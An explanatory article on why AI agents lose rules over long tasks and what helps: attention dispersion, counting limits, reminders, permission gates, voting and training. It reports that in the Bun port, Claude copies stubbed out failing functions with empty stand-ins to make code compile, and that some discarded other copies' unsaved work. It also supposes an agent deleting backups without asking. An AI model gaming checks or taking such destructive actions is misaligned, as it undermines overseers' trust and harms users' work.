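The half-life model is the case $k = 1$, and a $k$ below 1 means the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while for humans $k$ was about 0.37. The next table applies these three values of $k$ to a 50% time horizon of 12 hours.

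| $k$ | 1.2-hour task | 24-hour task | 120-hour task | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 10 minutes |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 84% | 35% | 6% | 37 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 41% | 20% | half a second |

A falling hazard rate improves the odds of success on very long tasks but lowers reliability on short ones. The figures in the last column are unreliable, though, because they depend heavily on which curve is fitted. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right. METR (2026) also notes that its curve has only two parameters, so the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon.

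These data don't show that agents become more reliable as they work. The studies compared short tasks with long ones and didn't track when individual runs went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate even if each task has a constant one, as in the earlier example with 10% and 0.1%.

METR's results suggest that much of an agent's failure depends on which task it gets rather than on bad luck during the run. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the half-life model, the agent would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these tasks, so it should succeed in all six runs on fewer than 7% of them.

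Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks adds much less difficulty for an AI system than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A failure rate per human minute therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks.

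### Random and systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail at random or consistently. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into *bias*, which repeats from run to run, and *variance*, which changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. Across the tasks and models they measured, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

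This seems to support the noise view, since random disturbances should produce failures that differ between runs. But sampling can produce the same scatter when the rule is intact in the record. For a rule that an agent either keeps or breaks, incoherence also adds little to the plain failure rate. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in a fraction $q$ of runs, and score a violation as 1 and compliance as 0. The average squared error is $q$, of which $q^2$ is bias and $q(1-q)$ is variance, so

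$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{q(1-q)}{q} = 1 - q.$$

If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs, its incoherence on that rule is automatically 90%. GPT-5 mini broke its speed rule in all ten runs by the ninth coding task, so its incoherence was zero by then. Incoherence is more informative for tasks with many possible wrong answers, because an agent that fails every time can still fail in different ways.

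### Sixteen steps and several days

Mittal's agents collapsed within sixteen steps, yet other agents work on a single task for hours or days. This is partly because Mittal tested old or small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gains in per-step reliability that seem modest can greatly extend an agent's horizon. If its error rate falls from one step in 50 to one in 5,000, its 50% horizon rises from 34 steps to about 3,500.

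The tasks differ even more than the models. On Mittal's hidden chain, every hop depends on the one before, and the model succeeds only if it reaches exactly the right node. A coding agent usually finds out about a mistake because a test fails or a program crashes, and it can then fix it. Many of its steps also don't affect the result; if it opens the wrong file, for example, it can open another.

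A small calculation shows how much repair can achieve. Let an agent spoil its work with probability $e$ at each step, and let it find and fix the fault with probability $r$ at each later step. In the long run, its work is faulty for a fraction

$$\frac{e}{e + r}$$

of the time. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 20\%$, this is about 5%, so the work is sound about 95% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The chance of 10,000 steps without any error is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. LeCun's argument holds for the flawless run and says nothing against the repaired one.

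An agent can repair an error only if it discovers it, which may be one reason why models do better on tasks with automatic checks than on tasks that need judgement. The error must also be reversible, unlike deleting a folder that has no other copy. For the agent with the backups, $p^n$ is therefore more accurate, with $n$ counting only the steps at which deleting something would help with the job. If the agent asks first in 99.9% of those cases, it has a 99% chance of keeping its rule through 10 of them and a 37% chance through 1,000. We can't tell from a 12-hour time horizon which of those numbers applies, because an agent can finish its task perfectly after deleting files that it should have asked about.

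## How well models keep a rule or a count across a long context

If nothing has cut or summarised the agent's record, the rule from step 0 is still in the context at step 9,200. The model may or may not use it, and fluent output doesn't tell us which. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, separate three properties that the phrase "long context" runs together. The *stability horizon* is how long a model can run before it gets worse at predicting the next token. The *access horizon* is how far back a change in the text can still affect the output. The *utility horizon* is how far back information can lie while the model still does well enough on a task that needs it. (Unlike the horizon used so far, all three are distances in tokens.)

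A model can keep predicting well over an unlimited stream even if it can recall only a short stretch of it. Suppose each token depends only on the 2,048 before it, and a model predicts perfectly from those 2,048. Its predictions never get worse as the stream grows, but if someone asks it for a random symbol from just before that window, it can only guess.

Cao and colleagues fed 128,000 tokens to a model that kept only the latest 2,048. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5.4 times its early value. A method called StreamingLLM also keeps the first four tokens of the stream, because many models give those a large share of attention and behave badly without them. StreamingLLM held perplexity to 1.04 times its early value. Yet on questions about facts from eight windows back, the model scored 25%, which is chance with four possible answers. A version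 that could search an outside store scored 78%, and one that kept the full text scored 96%.

Using a fact in a decision was harder than recalling it. At eight windows, the version with search got 73% of its decisions right. Guessing would have scored 33% on the decisions and 25% on the recall questions, so the gap is wider after accounting for chance.

An agent with its full record is like the version that kept the full text. The rule is within its access horizon, but it is unclear whether the rule is also within its utility horizon.

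### How attention thins out

A Transformer reads earlier text through many *attention heads*. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a score $s_i$, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the rule is a single token, and its score is 10 higher than that of $n$ other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

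$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}.$$

The rule's share of attention is about 96% with 1,000 other tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with 1,000,000. The share falls because the combined weight of the other tokens grows with their number, while the rule's own score stays the same.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this thinning, called *dispersion*, is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores in a head never differ by more than $\delta$, no token among $n$ can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. In a model with a finite vocabulary, one such limit holds for texts of any length, so every weight in a head that attends to the whole text must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp for sets of that size but spread out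 as the sets grew.

As with the noise theorem, how much this proof matters in practice depends exponentially on one number, the spread $\delta$. When Gemma 7B read about 4,000 tokens of code, $\delta$ averaged 5.8 across its heads but reached 32.7 in one. At a spread of 5.8, a single token can have at most about 8% of a head's weight in a text of that length, and 0.3% in a text of 100,000 tokens. A head with a spread of 32.7 could still put nearly all its weight on one token among a billion. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead a token needs to keep its weight grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the example above, a lead of 16.9 instead of 10 brings the rule's weight among a million tokens back to 96%.

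A rule can still influence the model when its attention weight is small. An attention head adds up every token's contribution, multiplied by its weight. If the other tokens' contributions are random and unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The rule's contribution is then $e^{10}/\sqrt{n}$ times as large as theirs, or about 22 times as large among a million tokens, even though its weight is only 2%. But contributions that point the same way don't cancel. If 9,000 steps of acting without asking all push the model towards acting again, a weight of 2% may well be too small to counter them.

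A model has many heads, and a single head that scores the rule far above other tokens can pass it on, provided later layers pick it out. *Sparse attention* avoids dispersion by giving some tokens a weight of exactly zero. One such method, α-entmax, can put all the weight on one token at any text length if that token's score leads the others by a fixed amount (2, when α is 1.5). *DashAttention* (2026) proves that a softmax over only the $k$ highest scores doesn't disperse either. But both methods make the failure more abrupt, because a rule that scores slightly too low has no influence through that head.

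### Rules stated early and needed late

In most earlier long-context tests, a model had to find a fact hidden in a long text. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites one called NoLiMa, in which the question shares no wording with the fact. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the later open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also did worse as texts got longer, and they made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one did worse on the longer texts.

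In such tests, the question specifies what the model should look for. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* points out that a standing rule differs because it always applies and isn't the answer to any question.

A model can do worse in a long context even when it finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Although the models could retrieve everything relevant, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was right before the question, so the distance between them can't fully explain the drop. A model may therefore follow a rule less reliably in a long context than in a short one, even when the rule is placed right before the action it covers.

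Length alone doesn't explain failures on long tasks either. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on coding tasks that required up to eight levels of dependent repairs. From the first level to the eighth, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came by the fourth level, but scores kept falling afterward. Among runs with similar context lengths, deeper tasks also scored lower.

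Adding rules lowers performance even when the prompt is short. IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov summarises, asked for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. By 80 rules, the share of essays that kept every rule had fallen to zero for all five. A model can score close to zero on this measure and still keep most rules, since one that keeps each rule 95% of the time, independently, would keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. An agent's user may care about only one of the 80 rules, in which case the 95% is the relevant figure.

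The closest match to the agent's problem is following a single rule over many turns, which *SEQUOR* (2026) tests in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. With one constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. Kutomanov reports a drop of more than 38% with several constraints at once and more than 40% when the user introduced them one after another. When the user replaced a constraint partway through, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. The recovery suggests that accuracy depends on how long a constraint has been in place, and the faster decline suggests that it also depends on the length of the conversation.

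Training can remove much of this decline. *When Instructions Change* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models lost 16 to 33 points over 30 turns of SEQUOR conversations, but only 3 after training with StateIF, a method that treats instructions as changing during a dialogue. The trained models still use attention, so attention dispersion can't have made the larger loss unavoidable at that length.

In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), the content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did. Compliance with identical instructions still ranged from 26% when they were in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated them.

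The long text can also be the model's own output. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on writing documents of up to 500 sections, some with special requirements. In the longest task, 100 sections had special requirements, and no model wrote more than 40 of those sections correctly. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell by 39% on average when users revealed a task bit by bit. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to models answering too soon and then relying on their own early mistakes, a pattern that resembles self-conditioning.

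None of these results comes from the newest Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models. The effects are in the same direction across many models, but they may be much smaller in today's models.

### Counting until it fails

Keeping a count is harder than keeping a rule, because the value changes with every item and no single token records it. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants, without tools, how many times a letter occurred in strings such as "a, a, a, a". They tested 16 random lengths at a time and moved on to longer strings as long as the average error stayed below 5% of the length. Every model failed at a length far below its context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted perfectly up to a point and then jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when these were far from the true count.

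A model can pass that 5% test without counting exactly. In a revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) instead defines *counting capacity* as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The typical model's accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items grew by only a tenth of its capacity.

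Capacity has not risen steadily with new releases, as the results for some recent models show.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 36 | 121 |

The 121 required a larger token budget than the other results. Dai and Fan measured three models in only one setting: Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Grok 4.6 reached 226. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between scores mean little.

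Extra reasoning rarely helped. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning both on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They also read 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Many models wrote the sequence out again and counted their own copy, and one wrote out the numbers up to 1,000 before returning to the actual string.

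### Whether models run out of internal states

In the May version, Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a finite set of count-like internal states, much as a person counts on fingers, and guess once these run out. They looked for such states in Gemma 3 27B, an open model that first erred at 27 items and then began to answer 60, and later 100. One direction in the model's internal activity closely tracked the true count while its answers were right, but stopped tracking it when the answers went wrong.

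Dai and Fan then used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. The receiving run had 10 items, and the donor runs had between 1 and 26, which they stretched or squeezed to fit 10 positions. Replacing the activity at the items changed the answer strongly around layer 31 of 62, while replacing it at the final token had an effect only in late layers, around layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the items in its middle layers and pass it to the final token later.

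This is good evidence that the count-like activity produces the answer while the model counts correctly. It is weaker evidence about what goes wrong after 27 items, because the model had counted correctly in every donor run. Dai and Fan tried to repair failed counts by moving the activity along the counting direction to where it should have been, but this didn't work reliably.

The disappearing relation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction fitted to small counts may not work for large ones. In the revised version, Dai and Fan examined six open models. Past the limit, the signal in the early layers kept rising with the true count in all six, though more slowly, while the signal in the last layer fell. So the models retain some information about the count but don't turn it into the right answer.

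Two other papers find an even sharper split between what a model represents and what it answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied five small Llama and Qwen models with lists of ten identical words. In the three that failed, the correct count could be read from the model's activity, but a block near the end of the network replaced it with a fixed wrong answer such as 8 or 14. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer 12 for lists of 11 words and 14 for lists of 15, which suggests a bias toward even numbers. A simple readout of its activity was far more accurate than its answers. These lists are much shorter than the ones on which large models fail, so the cause may differ.

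Past its counting limit, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually right. These errors are even harder to explain by a model running out of internal states for counting. The model reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written reasoning.

The thinning of attention over longer contexts doesn't explain the failures well either. A head can represent a count by spreading its attention evenly over $n$ items and one fixed token, which gives the fixed token a weight of $1/(n+1)$. The weights for neighbouring counts differ by about $1/n^2$, so the counts become harder to tell apart as $n$ grows. If random error stayed the same size, the length would have to more than double for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. The observed fall happens over a range of lengths about a tenth of the capacity, which favours a more abrupt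 cause, such as a limited set of states or a late block that overrides the count.

Dai and Fan also tested whether counting shares a limited resource with other work. In May, they had GPT-5.4 mini count markers while it answered a benchmark question. Reasoning and coding questions raised its counting errors more than either irrelevant code of the same length or a second count did. In the revised version, they repeated each measurement five times in two other models and found much less interference. Following a chain of links cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only task that may have reduced capacity was applying a rule to a grid, and its effect was not clearly different from that of extra text.

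The earlier version also suggested that a model that loses count becomes less able to follow its instructions, because 5% of replies in May contained no valid number. But in the revised version, more than half of such replies came from models that had run out of tokens.

### What written steps and tools change

Reasoning fails when models count identical items because they can't tie a note such as "37 so far" to a place in the string. It helps when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records about different cities, scattered through texts of up to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of models. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one and attended mainly to the next one each time, instead of spreading their attention over all the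 records at once.

With five records and reasoning on, Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy still fell from 100% to 43% as the text grew from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues suggest that the $p^n$ formula applies here, with one step for each record, so even a slightly higher risk of missing each record in a longer text compounds across records.

Claude Sonnet 5 could silently count only about 90 identical items, but Dai and Fan found that when it wrote out the values, it could follow a chain of 299 links and keep a running total through at least 320 updates. In the latter two tasks, each line of the text is different, so the model can find its place again.

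Rereading can even repair a damaged state. Dai and Fan gave Gemma 4 26B a written history of objects swapping places, then replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a different history. When the model answered at once, the change often moved its answers towards the other history, although the model could still report the last swap correctly. When it reasoned first, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. The correction view would call this restoration, with the written record as the valid state.

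A rule such as "Ask before deleting anything" has the same advantage as those histories, because it stays in one place where the model can find it again. The counting limit is more relevant to quantities that an agent tracks without writing them down, such as how many folders it has finished. Dai and Fan find that counting capacity correlates with METR's time horizon across 24 models, even after they control for general capability. But they found this by screening 66 benchmarks, and they don't claim that an agent needs to count well to do long tasks.

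A short program can count a string of any practical length exactly, so an agent with tools has little reason to count without one. But it still has to pass the program the right string. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it exactly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer sequences, Gemini dropped whole blocks of items and Claude added extra ones. A tool that reads the sequence from a stored file avoids this error, because the model passes only the file's name.

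## What reminders, outside records and voting achieve

A remedy can restore a disturbed state only if it has a correct copy of the rule. A reminder gets that copy from the user or the software, a permission gate has it in its code, and a vote relies on other samples from the same model. The source of the copy largely determines which failures a remedy can repair.

| Remedy | Storing | Reading | Applying | Choosing to obey |
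|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Yes, if its text comes from outside the record | Often | Only if it names the case at hand | Sometimes |
| Rule file or task list kept by software | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Tests or a permission gate | For what the code covers | For what the code covers | For what the code covers | For what the code covers |
| Voting | No | If lapses are random | If lapses are random | If lapses are random |
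| Training | No | Improves it | Improves it | Improves it |

### Restating the rule

If the agent with the backups adds 500 tokens per step, about 4.6 million tokens separate its rule from step 9,200. A reminder just before that step cuts the distance to a few hundred tokens. It doesn't shorten the rest of the record, so it can't undo any harm that comes from length alone.

A reminder can also repair a storing failure if its text comes from outside the record. If the software reinserts the rule after every compaction, each new stretch starts with the rule in place and the losses no longer multiply. A reminder that the model writes from its own summary is less reliable, because the rule may already be missing from the summary.

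Avni Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested reminders with 15 kinds of formatting rule, such as a required closing phrase. (Shubhra Mittal, who measured the collapse within sixteen steps, is a different researcher.) The basic prompt asked for a piece of writing that followed the rule, then added other work, such as a summary or up to five maths problems. The extra work lowered three models' compliance from 86–89% to 67–88%. Compliance rose to 90–100% when a second version of the prompt put the rule at the top under a capitalised heading and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above.

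The second version also changed the rule's wording and position and left out the original writing task, so the improvement can't be attributed to the closing sentence alone. The models had less to do, which may be why they often complied more than they had without any extra work.

Models were most likely to miss rules that apply at the end of a response. Adding one maths problem cut DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 percentage points, though this figure comes from only six prompts. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal attributes the difference to bans applying at every token, whereas a closing phrase applies only at the end. "Ask before deleting anything" is more like the closing phrase than a ban, because it has no effect until a deletion comes up. A reminder would probably help most at that point.

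*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, an agent whose software adds short reminders right before the decisions where the agent tends to go wrong, instead of repeating the whole system prompt every few turns. The software sends these reminders as user messages because models in early experiments complied with those noticeably more often than with system messages.

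Even a well-placed reminder may not work. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used software to detect particular errors in a coding agent's runs and insert a matching reminder at the relevant point. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, then corrected or avoided the error only 45.8% of the time. Reminders that covered only the next decision generally helped more than those that stayed in view for the whole task, and using both helped most. The task-wide reminders draw on the results of the final tests, so part of their benefit may come from new information rather than repetition.

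The effect of a reminder may also fade quickly. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had agents write a plan early in simulated household tasks. They then replayed each run with and without the plan and compared the model's internal activity before each action. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second (0 means no difference in direction). But both replays included the first action and its reasoning, which the agent had written with the plan in view, so the plan could still have influenced both. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time, so the effect does not fade in every model.

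Dongre and colleagues also saw drift resume in some models after a reminder. None of these studies varied how often the reminders came, so they don't show how many an agent needs.

A reminder restores only the information it contains. When Mehta and Datta cut the agent's record to the system prompt and the last four messages, success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding about six reminders per run gave 24.7%. With 150 runs per condition, the differences among the last three figures could easily be chance. A plan to heat some food is little use to an agent that no longer has a record of where the food is. A rule such as "Ask before deleting anything" depends less on other information, so repeating it should work better than repeating a plan.

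### Records and checks outside the model

If software copies a rule file into the prompt at every step, compaction can't remove the rule, and the rule stays close to each action. The file is safer than the agent's own notes as long as the agent can't edit it. A task list does the same for facts that change, such as which folders are finished. If a program updates the list, the agent doesn't have to keep a count, which models do badly. Neither the file nor the list helps when the model reads the rule and then misapplies or overrides it.

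A *permission gate* is a program between the agent and its tools that blocks certain actions until the user approves them. For the agent with the backups, it would intercept every delete command. It would work whether the agent had lost the rule, overlooked it, misapplied it or acted against it, because the gate doesn't depend on the model's state. This is a practical version of Rabin's advice to give a forbidden transition zero probability.

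But the gate stops only what its code covers. If it checks only for delete commands, it will miss an overwritten backup or a clean-up script that deletes files. The operating system could block all deletions, which would stop the script, but then the agent couldn't remove its own temporary files. If the gate requires the user's approval for each temporary file, the user may soon start approving requests without reading them. Many rules also need interpretation. For example, there is no obvious way to write "Don't delete anything we might need" as code.

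Automatic tests, by contrast, find an error after the agent has made it and leave the agent to repair it, so they suit mistakes that the agent can undo, like most mistakes in code.

### The port of Bun

A large programming project in May 2026 relied heavily on such tests. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

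No single agent had to remember the whole job. About 50 automated workflows divided it among up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. A written guide held the conventions for the translation, while the compiler and the tests produced lists of what remained. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software saved to a file and divided among the copies. For each batch, one copy wrote a fix and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning. A fourth copy then applied their corrections.

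Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check the new version. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

The checks missed some problems. When the goal was to make the code compile, some copies of Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. The finished version passed every test but had 19 known faults that the old one did not have, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line that updated data sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such lines in every build, but Rust leaves them out of the version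 that users receive.

Early on, copies of Claude that shared the same files ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved work. Sumner added a ban on those commands to the instructions, and the work resumed. Some tests could use up all of the machine's resources, which Sumner writes "needed stronger isolation than 'please'". The operating system then limited memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

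Sumner spent most of the port's 11 days watching the workflows and changing their instructions. Because some of the correction came from a person, the port doesn't show that one agent can keep a rule for that long.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can correct random errors even when nobody has written a test for them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

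GPT-4.1 mini chose each move in a fresh call. Each prompt contained the puzzle's rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer led every other by $k$ votes.

To find how often this goes wrong, suppose that each vote is independently right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains $r$ wrong votes, it must contain $r+k$ right ones, so its probability is

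$$p^{\,r+k}(1-p)^r.$$

Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability of this sequence is

$$p^{\,r}(1-p)^{r+k}.$$

The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever the value of $r$. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win overall. One answer or the other eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1, and

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

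At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, this is about one error in 970,000 decisions. That rate is still too high for this puzzle, because a million moves would contain about one error on average. The table shows how much a larger lead helps.

| Lead $k$ | Average votes per move at $p = 0.99$ | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves, $p = 0.99$ | Same, $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
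| 2 | 2.04 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The model's actual error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$. The run finished without error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, much like the number of copies in von Neumann's circuits. At $p = 0.99$, a 95% chance of a perfect run requires a lead of 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion.

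### Where voting stops helping

Voting removes errors only if the voters don't share them. In the Hanoi run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these responses chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers. If the positions had matched, the software would have counted both votes for the same wrong answer.

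The software also discarded badly formatted responses and those longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to about 10% in responses longer than about 700 tokens. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Without the filter, both were wrong on many more moves than that, and the filter reduced that number.

Voting increases errors when a model is wrong more often than it is right. At $p = 0.4$, requiring a lead of 3 votes raises the error rate from 60% to 77%, and requiring a lead of 10 raises it to 98%. If most samples from the agent with the backups didn't count overwriting a folder as deleting it, more votes would make the mistake more likely. Voting also can't restore a rule that a summary has dropped, because every sample is based on that same summary.

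Many tasks also don't split into steps as cleanly as the Tower of Hanoi, where each call can start from a short prompt because the next move depends only on the previous move and the current position. Putting several moves in one call is expensive because votes then have to match on the whole sequence. At $p = 0.99$, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one move per call. Every prompt also contained the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a given plan.

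Voting helped much less on the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues sampled parallel answers from Gemma3 12B, using as many tokens as written reasoning would, and took the majority. This improved results only slightly and fell short of both a larger model and written reasoning. One likely reason is that all the answers were based on the same long history, including its errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals only partly prevented self-conditioning and caused new problems. Gemma3 models with written reasoning improved at first, but the extra checking filled their context sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

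### Training models to keep constraints

Training can make a model more responsive to rules, so it needs fewer reminders. Activation capping keeps a model close to its assistant persona, and StateIF training helped models keep following instructions in conversations. Luo and colleagues' method, OPRD, applies to constraints and feedback in long coding tasks.

In this method, a model called the student first attempts a task without reminders. If its code passes the tests, training makes the same actions more likely. If the code fails, software writes reminders about what the student overlooked. A teacher, which starts as an identical copy of the student, then reads the failed run with the reminders added. For each token of the run, the teacher gives its own probabilities, and training reduces

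$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student without reminders} \,\|\, \text{teacher with reminders}),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The student gradually learns to act as if it had read the reminders.

Before this stage, Luo and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 examples of following reminders, which raised the share it followed from 49.3% to 77.1%. They then counted four kinds of error on 200 validation tasks, without reminders. The original Qwen3.5-4B made 446 errors, a version trained only on successful coding runs made 378, and the fully trained model made 222. Across three coding benchmarks, the average share of tasks solved rose from 36.6% to 47.9%. Giving the original model reminders during the task had raised it only to 39.2%.

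This is good evidence that training can reduce careless errors in coding, but weaker evidence about rules like "ask before deleting anything". Only some of the errors involve limits on what the agent may change, and the four kinds include ignoring a failed command and not checking an edit properly. The training reminders also targeted the same four kinds that the evaluation counted. Even after training, the model made more than one such error per task. Its benchmark runs could last at most 200 turns, a fiftieth of the length of the task with the backups. Training also can't recover a rule that a user gave during a task and a summary later dropped.

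### What the remedies cost

Reminders add relatively few tokens. Adding a 50-token reminder to each of 10,000 steps would add 500,000 tokens to the agent's 5 million. Reinserting it only after each compaction, about 31 times, would add about 1,550. But following a rule can reduce performance. In Avni Mittal's tests, models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on a multiple-choice benchmark when the prompt included a formatting rule and a reminder.

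Voting until one answer leads by 3 votes at least triples the number of calls. An agent could save money by voting only on commands that delete something, but the software would then need a way to recognise those commands. If it had one, it could stop them and ask the user instead.

Checks can cost much more to build than to run. The Bun port relied on a large existing test suite and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. Training is also expensive, but the developer pays for it once and every later task can benefit.

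A permission gate needs almost no computing, and its main drawback is that it takes up the user's time. If the agent tries to delete something ten times in 10,000 steps, answering ten questions is worth it to keep the backups. But if the agent deletes 1,000 temporary files, the user will need a narrower gate, such as one that asks only about files the agent didn't create.
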